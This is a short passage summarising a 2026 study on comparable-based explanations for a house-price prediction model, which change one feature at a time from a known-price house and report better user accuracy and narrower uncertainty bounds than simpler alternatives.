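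In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that resemble an estate agent's valuation. Each explanation starts with a similar house whose price is known and changes one feature at a time until it matches the house in question, showing how the model's prediction changes at each step. This method led to higher user accuracy and narrower uncertainty bounds than showing similar houses alone or adjusting their prices with a linear formula. Both measures suit a quantity, because an estimate that is 5,000 dollars off counts as better than one 50,000 dollars off.
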